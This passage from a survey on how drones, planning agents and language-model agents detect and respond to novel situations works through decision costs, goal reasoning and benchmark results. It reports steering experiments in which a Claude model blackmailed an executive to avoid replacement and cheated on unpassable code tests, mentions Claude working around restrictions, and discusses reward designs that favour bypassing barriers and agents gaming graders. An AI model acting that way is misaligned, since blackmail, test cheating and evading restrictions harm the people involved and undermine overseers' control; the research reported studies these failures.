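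A possible reply is to give the agent needs of its own. In Borotschnig's design, an unmet need, such as a low battery, produces a drive and a preference for a broad policy such as "approach" or "flee". Memories of similar situations add a second preference, but no details of what happened. This could help a drone balance several needs. But a need for charge or a safe temperature protects the drone. To protect the child, the designer would also have to make other people's safety one of the drone's needs.

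Human concerns also produce habits that an agent is better off without. Stussi and colleagues note that people who expect bad news they can't control may avoid useful information, such as by skipping medical screening. EMA similarly gives information-seeking a higher priority when control is high. But a drone may need information most when it has few options left, because one more look could reveal a clear patch of pavement.

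### Appraising with a model that may be wrong

Even with perfect appraisal formulas, an agent would still rely on its model of the world to work out what a situation means. A novelty alarm is a sign that this model may not apply, so appraisal is least reliable in novel situations, when the agent most needs it.

The burning debris example shows how much harm this can do if the drone's world model, trained without any fires, predicts an ordinary landing. The table uses the rewards from the earlier rollout example and assumes the true chance of losing the drone is 95%.

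| Landing | Chance of losing the drone | Expected return | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a clear pad | 2% | 7.8 | 0 |
| On burning debris, as the model predicts it | 2% | 7.8 | 0 |
| On burning debris, in reality | 95% | −94.5 | 102.3 |

The detector correctly raises an alarm, and the appraisal then cancels it. A simpler drone that diverted at every alarm would have survived. More simulations wouldn't help, because they would only make the wrong answer more precise.

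The oblivious agent in Hilpert and colleagues' corridor has the same problem, because nothing corrects its false certainty before it falls into the trap. Their equations include a number for how certain the agent is about its current state, but they set it to 1 throughout. Lowering it wouldn't be enough, because it scales good and bad evaluations alike. At a certainty of 0.5, a discrepancy that contributed −5 would contribute only −2.5, so doubt would make a bad situation look milder. The agent would also have to evaluate the other states it might be in.

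One remedy is broader knowledge, which AESOP gets from its language model. This fills many gaps, but not those about the particular machine, because text on the internet doesn't cover details such as whether this drone's worn motors can still lift it off a muddy pad.

A second remedy is to use several world models. Suppose four models predict a 2% chance of a crash and a fifth predicts 20%. The average is 5.6%, which gives landing an expected return of 3.8. Diverting to the field gives only 2, so the drone lands. Under the most pessimistic model, the expected return from landing is −12, so a drone that relied on its worst forecast would divert. This rule is safer, but it works only if at least one model predicts a high enough risk. Five networks trained on the same records may all predict 2%, and Haider and colleagues found that the models in an ensemble often make the same overconfident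 mistakes.

The third remedy is caution by default, where the drone treats an alarm as relevant unless it has positive evidence that its model is reliable in this kind of scene. Diverting from a harmless novelty loses 5.8 points (7.8 minus 2), while landing on an unrecognised fire loses 96.5. If every hazard is as bad as the fire, diverting is better on average when more than about 5.7% of alarms are real hazards. This default therefore needs a detector with few false alarms. In the earlier threshold example, only 1.8% of alarms were real, so it would have done more harm than good.

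Caution can also perpetuate itself. Prasad's anxious agents could choose between a valuable goal at the end of a lava-lined corridor and a safer goal worth 15% as much. After training with the penalty, they always chose the safer one. Prasad then removed the penalty and continued training, but the agents still chose the valuable goal only 20% of the time on average. They kept getting rewards from the safer route, so they rarely discovered that the other was better. Temporarily penalising the safer route raised that rate to 93%. A drone that avoids every poster will never learn that posters are harmless unless someone reviews its alarms.

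Of these three remedies, only caution still works when every model makes the same mistake. The other two are best used to reduce the disruption that caution causes, for example when a language model recognises a poster and the drone does not need to divert.

### Human-like emotions and better decisions

Researchers often judge appraisal models by how well they match people's emotions. Marsella and colleagues argue that the right test depends on the purpose. A psychologist needs a model that resembles people, while a robot's designer needs one that improves the robot's performance. A model can meet one of these needs without meeting the other. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) compared 26 agents in four environments on three measures of intrinsic motivation, meaning objectives that agents pursue without an external task. All three were more closely related to how human-like an agent's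 behaviour was than to its reward.

Tests of language models have a similar limitation. One part of *CAREBench* (2026) replaces a person's own explanation of an event with an outside observer's, then checks whether the model's predicted appraisals and emotions change as the human ratings do. A good result would show that the model is sensitive to how people evaluate events, which is useful in a tutor, but not that the model can evaluate its own situation.

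*EmoLLM* (2026), which adds a structured graph of appraisals to a language model's reasoning, illustrates the difference between emotional fit and success. Removing the graph consistently lowered the scores for emotional state and empathy. Removing a different component, which rewarded the model for taking the other person's perspective, caused the most notable fall in success rate.

A few studies have compared how well agents perform with and without appraisal-like signals. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, review work in which agents achieved more when they received extra rewards based on such signals. But *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* describes a later search for the best general-purpose reward of this kind. The result was the ordinary task reward plus a small exploration bonus that shrank as the agent learned.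 This suggests that much of the benefit comes from exploration.

In *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed (2024) reported that an agent with rewards based on motivational relevance outperformed an ordinary agent in a grid world with moving obstacles. The ordinary agent won 26 of 33 episodes. However, they defined relevance as closeness to the goal, so the extra reward helped direct the agent toward it. The results also came from single training runs.

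Prasad's 2026 study repeated each condition ten times. In this comparison, the agents used the six appraisals to estimate future reward, but the rewards stayed the same. The table gives the average success rates, including that of a control that received random numbers instead of appraisals.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Random numbers | Appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
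| Lava with a gap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lava crossing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choice of risky or safe goal | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Agents with appraisals didn't outperform the ordinary agent in any environment. In three environments, the ordinary agent already succeeded every time, so there was no room for improvement. In the last one, agents with appraisals chose the more valuable goal 53% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent. Prasad wanted to model disorders rather than improve performance, and some of the variables don't measure what their names suggest. The table is therefore stronger evidence against these six formulas than against appraisal in general.

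Anthropic's research on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers a different kind of evidence, because nobody built an appraisal module into the model. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, then averaged the activity for each emotion to find its pattern.

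These patterns respond to meaning as well as to particular words. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user reported taking 1,000, although only one digit differed. When a user asked about an attached contract that wasn't there, the pattern for "surprised" rose sharply as the model detected the missing file. The patterns also vary along dimensions that resemble human ones. Across 45 emotions, one of the two main dimensions correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and the other with their ratings of intensity (0.66).

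The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual patterns while the model worked, a technique called steering. In one test, the model plays an assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it must write code for tests that no honest solution can pass.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the code tests |
|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | 72% | about 70% |
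| Less "desperate" | 0% | about 5% |
| More "calm" | 0% | about 10% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | about 65% |

Without steering, an earlier version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. The test used this version because the released one too often identified the scenario as a test. In one coding example, the steered model cheated with no sign of desperation in its text.

These experiments are good evidence that representations of emotion influence what the model does. They don't show that the representations improve its decisions, because the researchers didn't compare it with a model that lacked them. The representations are also of emotion concepts, not appraisal variables such as coping potential, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

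The results also show why resemblance to people is a poor goal for a designer. The patterns matched human ratings fairly well, and under "desperate" steering the model cut corners, somewhat as a desperate person might. More calm isn't a general remedy either, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that it made the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to agree with a user who was wrong.

The emotion patterns may be more useful as a warning. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* suggests monitoring them during training and use, so that a spike in the desperation pattern triggers closer scrutiny of the model's output. The same signal could cover many situations nobody listed in advance, although a monitor would still need a threshold and a measured false-alarm rate.

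## Choosing a response to a novel situation

A drone that finds an unfamiliar object on its landing pad can carry on, give up the delivery, or choose one of several options in between. The table lists the options from least to most ambitious. The later ones can achieve more but require the agent to understand the situation better.

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue while watching | Time to react later | The last chance to avoid harm passes before the evidence is clear |
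| Slow down or gather information | A sensor or viewpoint that could settle the question | The closer look uses up charge or brings the agent nearer to the danger |
| Stop or use a fallback | A safe state within reach | The fallback is dangerous too, or false alarms trigger it constantly |
| Ask a person | Someone who is available and understands the scene | The answer is late or wrong, or the agent is too confident to ask |
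| Replan | A model that still predicts what actions will do | The new plan relies on the same wrong model |
| Repair the model | Observations that fit one explanation better than its rivals | The repair fits recent data but gets the cause wrong |
| Change the goal | A ranking of goals that covers the new situation | The agent competently does the wrong thing |

An agent can also combine them, for example by slowing down while it waits for a person to answer.

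### When to stop and when to ask

Suppose that stopping costs 20, an accident costs 2,000, and stopping always prevents the accident. If $p$ is the probability of an accident, continuing has an expected cost of $2000p$. The agent should stop when

$$2000\,p>20,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{20}{2000}=1\%$$

Stopping can be worthwhile even when most stops turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a stop costs 20, an accident costs 2,000, and the probability of an accident is 2%. The agent will stop an average of 50 times for each accident it prevents, but those stops cost 1,000 in total, half the cost of the accident.

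Suppose the agent can also ask a person who can always tell whether the danger is real and who charges 5 per question. The agent pays 5 every time and stops only if the danger is real, so asking has an expected cost of $5+20p$.

| Probability of an accident | Continue | Stop | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 20 | 5.02 | Continue |
| 0.5% | 10 | 20 | 5.10 | Ask |
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 6 | Ask |
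| 80% | 1,600 | 20 | 21 | Stop |

Asking is best between about 0.25% and 75%. This range narrows as the price of asking rises and disappears at 19.80, where the agent does no worse by deciding for itself.

The range is also very sensitive to the accuracy of the answers. If the person overlooks 5% of real dangers, the expected loss from asking rises to $5+119p$, because an overlooked danger leads to an accident. Stopping without asking then becomes the better choice when the probability of danger exceeds about 13%, instead of 75%. A second look with a camera can be analysed in the same way, using its own loss and error rate.

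### When the probability is unreliable

The rule needs a probability, but the agent's estimate usually comes from a model of familiar conditions. Say the model puts the risk at 0.2%, so the agent would continue. If there is a 10% chance that the model doesn't apply here, and landings in such cases end in an accident 10% of the time, the overall risk is

$$0.9\times0.2\%+0.1\times10\%=1.18\%$$

The agent should now stop, although its model's estimate hasn't changed. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

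A designer can't estimate either of those 10% figures from nominal data, but one who doesn't trust them can work with a range instead. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, continuing has an expected loss of between 2 and 200, while stopping always has a loss of 20. Continuing could therefore be as much as 180 worse than stopping, but stopping could be at most 18 worse than continuing, so stopping is the more sensible of the two. Asking the reliable person is better still, because its expected loss is no more than 7 anywhere in the range.

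Records of past alarms can narrow the range, though slowly. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of alarms of some kind are dangerous, a designer needs about 300 harmless ones in a row. A delivery company could collect that many alarms about posters but probably not about smoke, and it can't use the poster alarms to estimate how often smoke alarms are dangerous.

### When stopping is unsafe

A robot arm can usually freeze above a table, but a drone that switches off its motors falls. If a fallback has its own accident risk $q$, the agent should use it only when

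$$2000\,p>20+2000\,q,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>1\%+q$$

When the agent has several fallbacks, it compares the expected loss of each. In this example, the unfamiliar object makes landing on the pad carry a 5% risk, and a late parcel counts as a loss of 20.

| Option | Accident risk, half-full battery | Expected cost | Accident risk, nearly empty battery | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
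| Land on the pad | 5% | 100 | 5% | 100 |
| Fly to the field | 1% | 40 | 10% | 220 |
| Land on nearby pavement | 3% | 80 | 3% | 80 |
| Switch off the motors | 100% | 2,020 | 100% | 2,020 |

The drone should fly to the field if its battery is half full. If the battery is nearly empty, it should land on the pavement, or on the pad despite the object if there is no clear pavement.

Asking a question also carries a higher expected loss in the air. If hovering for an answer uses enough charge to add one percentage point to the risk of reaching the field, the wait adds 20 to the expected loss, as much as a late parcel does. This is a good reason to use AESOP's method, which keeps the fallbacks within reach while the drone continues towards the pad.

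### Pairing a description with a response

This comparison of responses assumes that the agent already has a short list of sensible ones. Liu and colleagues build that list by pairing responses with characterisations, which describe the novelty in terms the agent already knows. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests. If it meets an unknown person with luggage, it welcomes them, asks their name and takes pictures so that it can recognise them next time. If the person has no luggage, it does nothing, because greeting them isn't part of its job. If it meets something moving that isn't a person, it notifies staff.

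An agent needs to describe a novel situation only in enough detail to choose a response. A self-driving car should work out whether an unfamiliar object is on the road and whether it is moving, but it can ignore unfamiliar objects in shop windows. The car may also respond to something unfamiliar as it would to something similar, such as by treating an animal that looks like a pig as a pig. This is reasonable for an animal that wanders into the road, but risky when things look alike and behave differently, as wet concrete and ice do.

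When the agent can't characterise a novelty, it uses a default response. The hotel robot does nothing or reports to staff, and the car slows down as soon as possible. The car can also ask its passenger about a black patch on the road, learn that it is tar, and remember the answer. It should slow down before asking, since at 15 metres per second it would travel 75 metres during a five-second conversation.

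A default response has to be tolerable in the situations the agent understands least, so the designer should choose it separately for each setting. Braking hard is a poor default for a car with a lorry close behind it. Even a safe default can be slow. Molineaux and Aha (2014), in *Learning Unknown Event Models*, describe an autonomous underwater vehicle that detects an oil plume it has no model of. It could surface and report the plume, but surfacing would take hours. If it could learn how the plume spreads, it might find the source instead.

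The default response also protects the agent only when the agent detects that its description of the scene has failed. A designer could therefore have the agent use the default whenever the novelty score stays high, unless the description explains what made the scene unusual.

### Goal-driven autonomy

Fixed pairs of descriptions and responses are too limited for an agent that works alone on a long mission. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced a framework in which an agent can change its own goals when something unexpected happens. The paper's agent, ARTUE, controls vessels in a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers.

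ARTUE's planner produces a list of actions together with the state it expects after each one. While it carries out the plan, the agent performs four tasks:

1. It detects a discrepancy by comparing what it observes with what it expected.
2. It looks for an explanation. ARTUE adds or removes events, or changes its assumptions about the starting conditions, until it has a history consistent with its observations.
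3. It forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one, using rules written by experts.
4. It manages competing goals by pursuing the one with the highest priority.

One scenario shows how these tasks fit together. A ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm arises. The agent expected calm weather, so it detects a discrepancy and explains it as an approaching storm. It then forms the goal of sheltering the ship, which has a higher priority than delivering the cargo, and the planner works out a route to shelter. Another vessel is sinking, so the agent also has to consider a rescue.

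Some discrepancies need only a new plan. *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) describes a helicopter sent to identify a ship in the same simulator. The ship turns around, so the helicopter flies to the wrong place and never sees it. Once the agent has worked out that the ship changed course, it can send the helicopter somewhere else without changing its goal.

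Aha (2018) argues in *Goal Reasoning* that an agent needs this ability only if its operator isn't always available and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance. These conditions fit an underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks well, but they hardly fit a delivery drone with a good radio link and a few fallbacks.

ARTUE performed well in the naval scenarios, and Molineaux, Klenk and Aha found that every component contributed. In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) object that this doesn't show a separate goal-reasoning system is necessary. They compare it to an engine that runs badly without its carburettor but might run better still with fuel injection.

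An agent can choose its response to a novel situation by pursuing one permanent goal, to minimise cost. In a test on a small grid, such an agent controlled a navy ship protecting four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines. The agent generates 30 possible placements of the submarines, plans five steps ahead for each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. It began to patrol without being told to. Its costs were lower than those of ships that followed a fixed patrol or reacted to attacks, and only an agent that could see the submarines did better.

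McKenney and Ruml didn't run ARTUE on this task, so their test shows that a planner can do without explicit goals but not that it would beat ARTUE. Someone also has to set the costs. They made losing a cargo ship twice as costly as losing the navy ship, which is the same kind of judgement as setting ARTUE's priorities. But costs let the agent weigh a small chance of a large loss against a certain small one, as in the stopping rule. For a drone with few objectives, planning with costs seems the simpler design.

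### Repairing the model

A new plan or goal won't help an agent that still mispredicts the effects of its actions. HYDRA, an agent reviewed in *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei et al., 2024), plays Angry Birds with a general-purpose planner. When its predictions don't match what it observes, it searches for small changes to its planning model that reduce the mismatch.

The same idea works for a drone that climbs too slowly. Its model might be

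$$\text{climb rate}=c\,(\text{power}-h)$$

where $h$ is the power needed to hover and $c$ is the extra climb rate for each percentage point above that. With $c=0.1$ and $h=40$, the model predicts 2 metres per second at 60% power, but the drone climbs at only 1.5. Raising $h$ to 45 would explain this. So would lowering $c$ to 0.075. Two more readings, at 50% and 70% power, distinguish the repairs (all speeds are in metres per second):

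| Power | Observed | Old model | Repair: $h=45$ | Repair: $c=0.075$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The drone needs more power to hover, perhaps because the parcel is heavier than its label states. It can now recalculate whether it has enough charge to reach the field. If it had stopped at the first reading, it could have chosen the wrong repair and underestimated how fast it can climb away from danger at full power.

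This kind of repair can adjust only the model's quantities, and no value of $c$ or $h$ represents a fire. FoolMeTwice, which Molineaux and Aha developed from ARTUE, can add a new kind of event. It first tries to explain its observations with events it already knows. An ordinary change to the explanation carries a penalty of 1, and an unexplained observation carries a penalty of 10, so it favors familiar causes. If something remains unexplained, it infers that an unknown event has occurred and compares the situations in which the event could have occurred with those in which it didn't.

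An example from *The Princess Bride* illustrates how FoolMeTwice learns from surprises. Buttercup walks into a swamp, suddenly sinks, and needs someone to pull her out. The agent learns a rule that she starts to sink whenever she is somewhere sandy, and can use it to plan a safer route. In simulated navigation tasks, agents that learned such rules finished significantly faster than agents that didn't. If a rule later makes a false prediction, FoolMeTwice can discard it and learn again. However, the agent has to survive the first surprise to use what it learned.

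### Learning a way past an obstacle

Sometimes the agent knows which step failed but has no action that would fix it. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with reinforcement learning for such cases. The agent follows its plan until an action fails to have its expected effect, then learns by trial and error how to get past that step. It receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching a state from which it can resume the plan, and loses 1 for each other action it takes. It loses 350 if it gets past the failed step but can no longer reach the goal, for example because it has wasted its materials. The agent stores the working skill for the next time the same action fails.

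The test environment was a grid world inspired by the video game Minecraft, where the agent has to make a pogo stick. This requires rubber, which the agent normally gets from ordinary trees. In the hardest test, only a new kind of tree gives rubber, and the agent has to stand one block away from it, place a tap in front of it and then extract the rubber. The planner has no term for "one block away", so it couldn't have found this solution by itself. After getting the rubber, the agent gets stuck again because it can't break the new tree, and it has to learn a way past that too.

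RAPid-Learn took about 28,500 steps to adapt and then succeeded in 95% of attempts. The two competing methods started from a policy trained in the original environment, and neither found a reliable solution. The table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with the faster of these two methods.

| Novelty | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | Success | Competitor: steps to adapt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
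| Rubber needs a new tree and a tap | 28,500 | 95% | Never adapted | – |
| Trees need an axe, and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must fetch | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| Trees give planks only when scraped | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

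The gain in speed is large, but the final success rate isn't always better. This version of RAPid-Learn guides its exploration by favouring new actions and the action that failed, especially those it has tried least. In the scraping test, a version without that guidance did better, with 96% success after only 1,720 steps. In the test where the agent must fetch an axe, two other versions reached 84% and 85%, below both competitors.

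A real drone could rarely learn this way. At 10 decisions per second, 28,500 steps would take 47 minutes of trial and error, and unlike a failed attempt in a game, a crash can't be undone. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that interactions require far more resources on real robots. The method also reacts only when an action fails, so if the expected effect of landing is that the drone is on the pad, a landing on burning debris would count as a success.

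### Acting on a mistaken view of the situation

Changing its goal can keep an agent from detecting its own mistake. Suppose ARTUE mistakes harmless clouds for a storm and takes the ship to port. Once the ship is in shelter, everything matches the new plan, so ARTUE detects no discrepancy, even though the cargo never arrives. The problem resembles distancing in EMA, which eases distress by lowering the importance of a threatened goal.

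Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, tested how well human supervision might correct an agent's mistakes in choosing goals. They built a version of the agent ARTUE that learns which goals to pursue by asking an expert (simulated by a program in the tests). It usually asks when the situation is unlike those it remembers. The expert can also criticise its choices afterwards. For instance, if the agent resumed a delivery after a storm because it didn't recognise that a nearby ship's call for help mattered, the expert would later explain that it should have gone to help.

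With criticism after every mistake, the agent reached 90% of the performance of the original ARTUE after 5 training runs in one scenario and 15 in another. Less frequent criticism mostly just slowed its learning. Without any criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it made a wrong assumption early on and so never asked the right question. Someone should therefore review the decisions an agent was confident about, as well as answer its requests for help.

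Working around an obstacle is dangerous when the obstacle is there for a reason. RAPid-Learn gives the agent the same reward however it gets past the failed step, and subtracts 1 for each step it takes. If workers had put a barrier across a landing pad, a drone with this reward would score higher for knocking it over than for waiting until they removed it. Language-model agents can behave similarly. In most of the incidents in Anthropic's October 2026 report, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

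An agent has good reason to ask before switching goals, even when it is usually right. Suppose switching gains 30 if the agent has understood the situation and loses 500 if it hasn't. At 90% confidence, the expected result of switching is $0.9\times30-0.1\times500=-23$, so the agent should keep its original goal. It would need to be more than 94% confident to switch on its own. If a reliable person can check its explanation first, and checking reduces the result by 5, the expected result of asking is $0.9\times30-5=22$.

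Aha lists several responses to a discrepancy that don't require a new goal, including continuing the plan, repairing it, replacing it and postponing the goal. A designer could let a drone choose among these by itself but require approval for any goal that isn't on a list agreed beforehand. An underwater vehicle that can't call for approval would need a longer list of approved goals. In both cases, the agent should not be able to postpone or drop safety limits such as keeping clear of bystanders.

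## How language-model agents handle unexpected information

An agent built on a large language model usually has no separate novelty detector. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model reads that text before writing its next command. The model doing the task is therefore also the only part of the agent that can detect anything unexpected.

### Solutions left in plain sight

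In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested agents for what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They left the complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it.

The researchers used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified asks agents to fix reported bugs in real software, and AppWorld asks them to do everyday tasks, such as managing email and calendars, in simulated apps. In the first two, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command described in its documentation as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

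An agent discovers the solution when the output of one of its commands shows the file or the documentation. It interacts with the solution when it opens the file, runs it or calls the command. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts in which the agent discovered the solution, then the share in which it interacted with it.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
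| gpt-oss-120b | 81%, 37% | 98%, 17% | 98%, 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79%, 50% | 53%, 6% | 100%, 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80%, 50% | 94%, 15% | 91%, 6% |

The planted solutions helped less than one might expect. With gpt-oss-120b, the success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench. In a harder version of Terminal-Bench, the researchers encrypted the solution and left a note explaining how to decrypt it. The interaction rate fell to about 20% and the success rate to 38%, below the rate with no planted solution. Perhaps the agent got stuck on the decryption in some attempts.

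Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. They tested both in two scaffolds, the programs that run the agent's loop and pass commands back and forth. With gpt-oss-120b, adding the editor reduced interaction on SWE-Bench from 16.0% to 8.4% in one scaffold and from 17.4% to 11.3% in the other. The researchers write that restricting agents to a command line roughly doubles interaction, but this is true only of the first scaffold. They suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing and looks around less.

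More reasoning helped on some tasks. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium to high increased interaction on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 28% to 37%, but interaction on AppWorld never rose above 0.5%.

Prompting also raised interaction on Terminal-Bench, from 23% with a basic prompt to 29% with an added instruction to explore first, and to 37% with a further instruction to investigate every file the agent found before going on. Even with that last prompt, which produced the 37% in the table, gpt-oss-120b failed to interact with the solution in more than half of the attempts where it saw it.

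The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld's own training tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld. The narrowly trained copy interacted with the solution in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the broadly trained copy. It was more likely to succeed on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but slightly less likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%). Narrow training seems to have made the model better at one approach and less likely to try others.

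Engländer and colleagues conclude that making agents more curious also improves their ordinary performance, but the evidence is mixed. The prompt with the most interaction also had the highest success rate on the unmodified Terminal-Bench, 44.5% against 40.0% for the basic prompt. However, the editor tool reduced interaction and raised the success rate in every configuration, in the most extreme case from 5.8% to 50.8% on the unmodified SWE-Bench. A team that chooses tools by success rate alone could easily end up with a less attentive agent without knowing it.

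### Overlooking the answer or declining to cheat

A more flattering explanation for the low interaction rates is that an agent may leave a planted answer alone because using it looks like cheating. Developers try to train models not to game their tests, so a well-trained model ought to avoid a file called solution.sh that it finds during a test.

The paper partly addresses this by using a second copy of GLM-4.7 to review every attempt in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. The second copy read the agent's reasoning over the next three turns and sorted it into one of five categories. The ranges below cover gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 on all three benchmarks.

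| What the agent's reasoning contained | Share of ignored solutions |
|---|---|
| No mention of the solution | 50.0% to 99.6% |
| A mention, but no plan to look at it | 0.2% to 44.6% |
| Suspicion that it was a trap | 0% |
| A stated preference for its own approach | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| A plan to look at it that came to nothing | 0% to 3.1% |

No category is specifically for agents that ignored a solution because they thought using it would be cheating. An agent that wrote this reason down would fit best under a preference for its own approach, which covers at most 4.9% of cases. But the judge could also have classified a brief objection as "a mention, but no plan", which accounts for 44.6% of the solutions that gpt-oss-120b ignored on Terminal-Bench. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always include its motives.

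A test of file names is better evidence against the cheating explanation. The researchers renamed the Terminal-Bench file from solution.sh to README.md, an innocent name for a file that agents routinely open. If agents had been avoiding the file because it looked like an answer key, they should have opened it more often under the new name. The interaction rate was nearly the same, at 37.5% for README.md and 37.1% for solution.sh.

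The researchers also prompted the agent, at the moment of discovery, to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and interaction rose from 37% to 53%. When the task itself told the agent to run the file, interaction was 95% and the success rate was 82%, so the agents were able to use the solution. This result fits both explanations, though, because the instruction draws attention to the file and also gives permission to run it.

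Inattention is the likelier explanation for most cases in these models, though the paper doesn't rule out that some agents were declining to cheat. This may not hold for other models. The study covered open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning) and none of the Claude, Gemini or newer GPT models. If a developer has trained a model hard not to game tests, a low interaction rate could be a good sign, but testing that would require changing the experiment.

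### Breaking one assumption

An experiment avoids this ambiguity if the unexpected thing is an obstacle the agent has to deal with. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a system called AGNI to create such obstacles automatically. They count a change as novel only if it breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to work, which is narrower than the definitions of novelty that other researchers use. AGNI uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 throughout:

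1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary command-line task several times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model lists what those attempts took for granted, such as being able to save files in a folder called /workspace.
3. It changes the environment so that one of these assumptions is false, for example by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the grading stay the same.
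4. AGNI checks that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one succeeds.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task. AGNI keeps it only if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt dealt with the change, and none of the attempts gamed the grader.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of ordinary and changed tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds, and the agent is not told about it. The table gives success rates on the ordinary tasks, then on the changed ones.

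| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0%, 74.5% | 93.2%, 71.7% | 88.8%, 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5%, 61.9% | 65.0%, 39.5% | 75.9%, 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7%, 74.7% | 83.6%, 58.3% | 73.8%, 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4%, 74.2% | 70.2%, 49.3% | 66.0%, 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6%, 29.4% | 52.7%, 17.6% | 28.0%, 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9%, 35.5% | 48.3%, 16.6% | 40.0%, 16.6% |
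| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5%, 23.6% | 32.4%, 10.3% | 21.1%, 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1%, 53.4% | 63.6%, 37.6% | 56.2%, 39.8% |

Every model did worse on changed tasks than on ordinary ones in every collection. Performance on ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ordinary tasks but 12 points lower on changed ones.

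GPT-5.5's scores are probably inflated, because the benchmark contains only tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved at least once in both versions. Comparisons among the other six models are more reliable. The changes were based on GPT-5.5's strategies but appear relevant to models that work differently, since agents encountered the changed component in 91% to 99% of attempts and rarely succeeded without having to deal with it.

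The list of models includes no Claude or Gemini model, and it is already dated because GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro have come out since. Newer models may well have a smaller gap.

More reasoning helped here too, up to a point. Success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 22.2% to 35.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi-2.6 peaked at 74.7% at medium effort and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

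A changed task can be harder simply because it takes more work, even for an agent that knows about the change. To separate this from the difficulty of finding out, the researchers ran a third version in which the instructions disclosed the exact change without suggesting what to do about it. They then calculated how much of the lost performance came back:

$$\rho=\frac{P_{\text{disclosed}}-P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}-P_{\text{changed}}}$$

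where each $P$ is a success rate. Disclosure recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% depending on the model. So most of the loss came from having to discover and understand the change during the task, and a bit more than a quarter remained even when the agent knew about it from the start.

### From recognising a change to acting on it

Singh and colleagues also had a judge based on GPT-5.5 review each attempt turn by turn and label how far the agent got. The table compares two of the models, and its last row gives their success rates on the same tasks.

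| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
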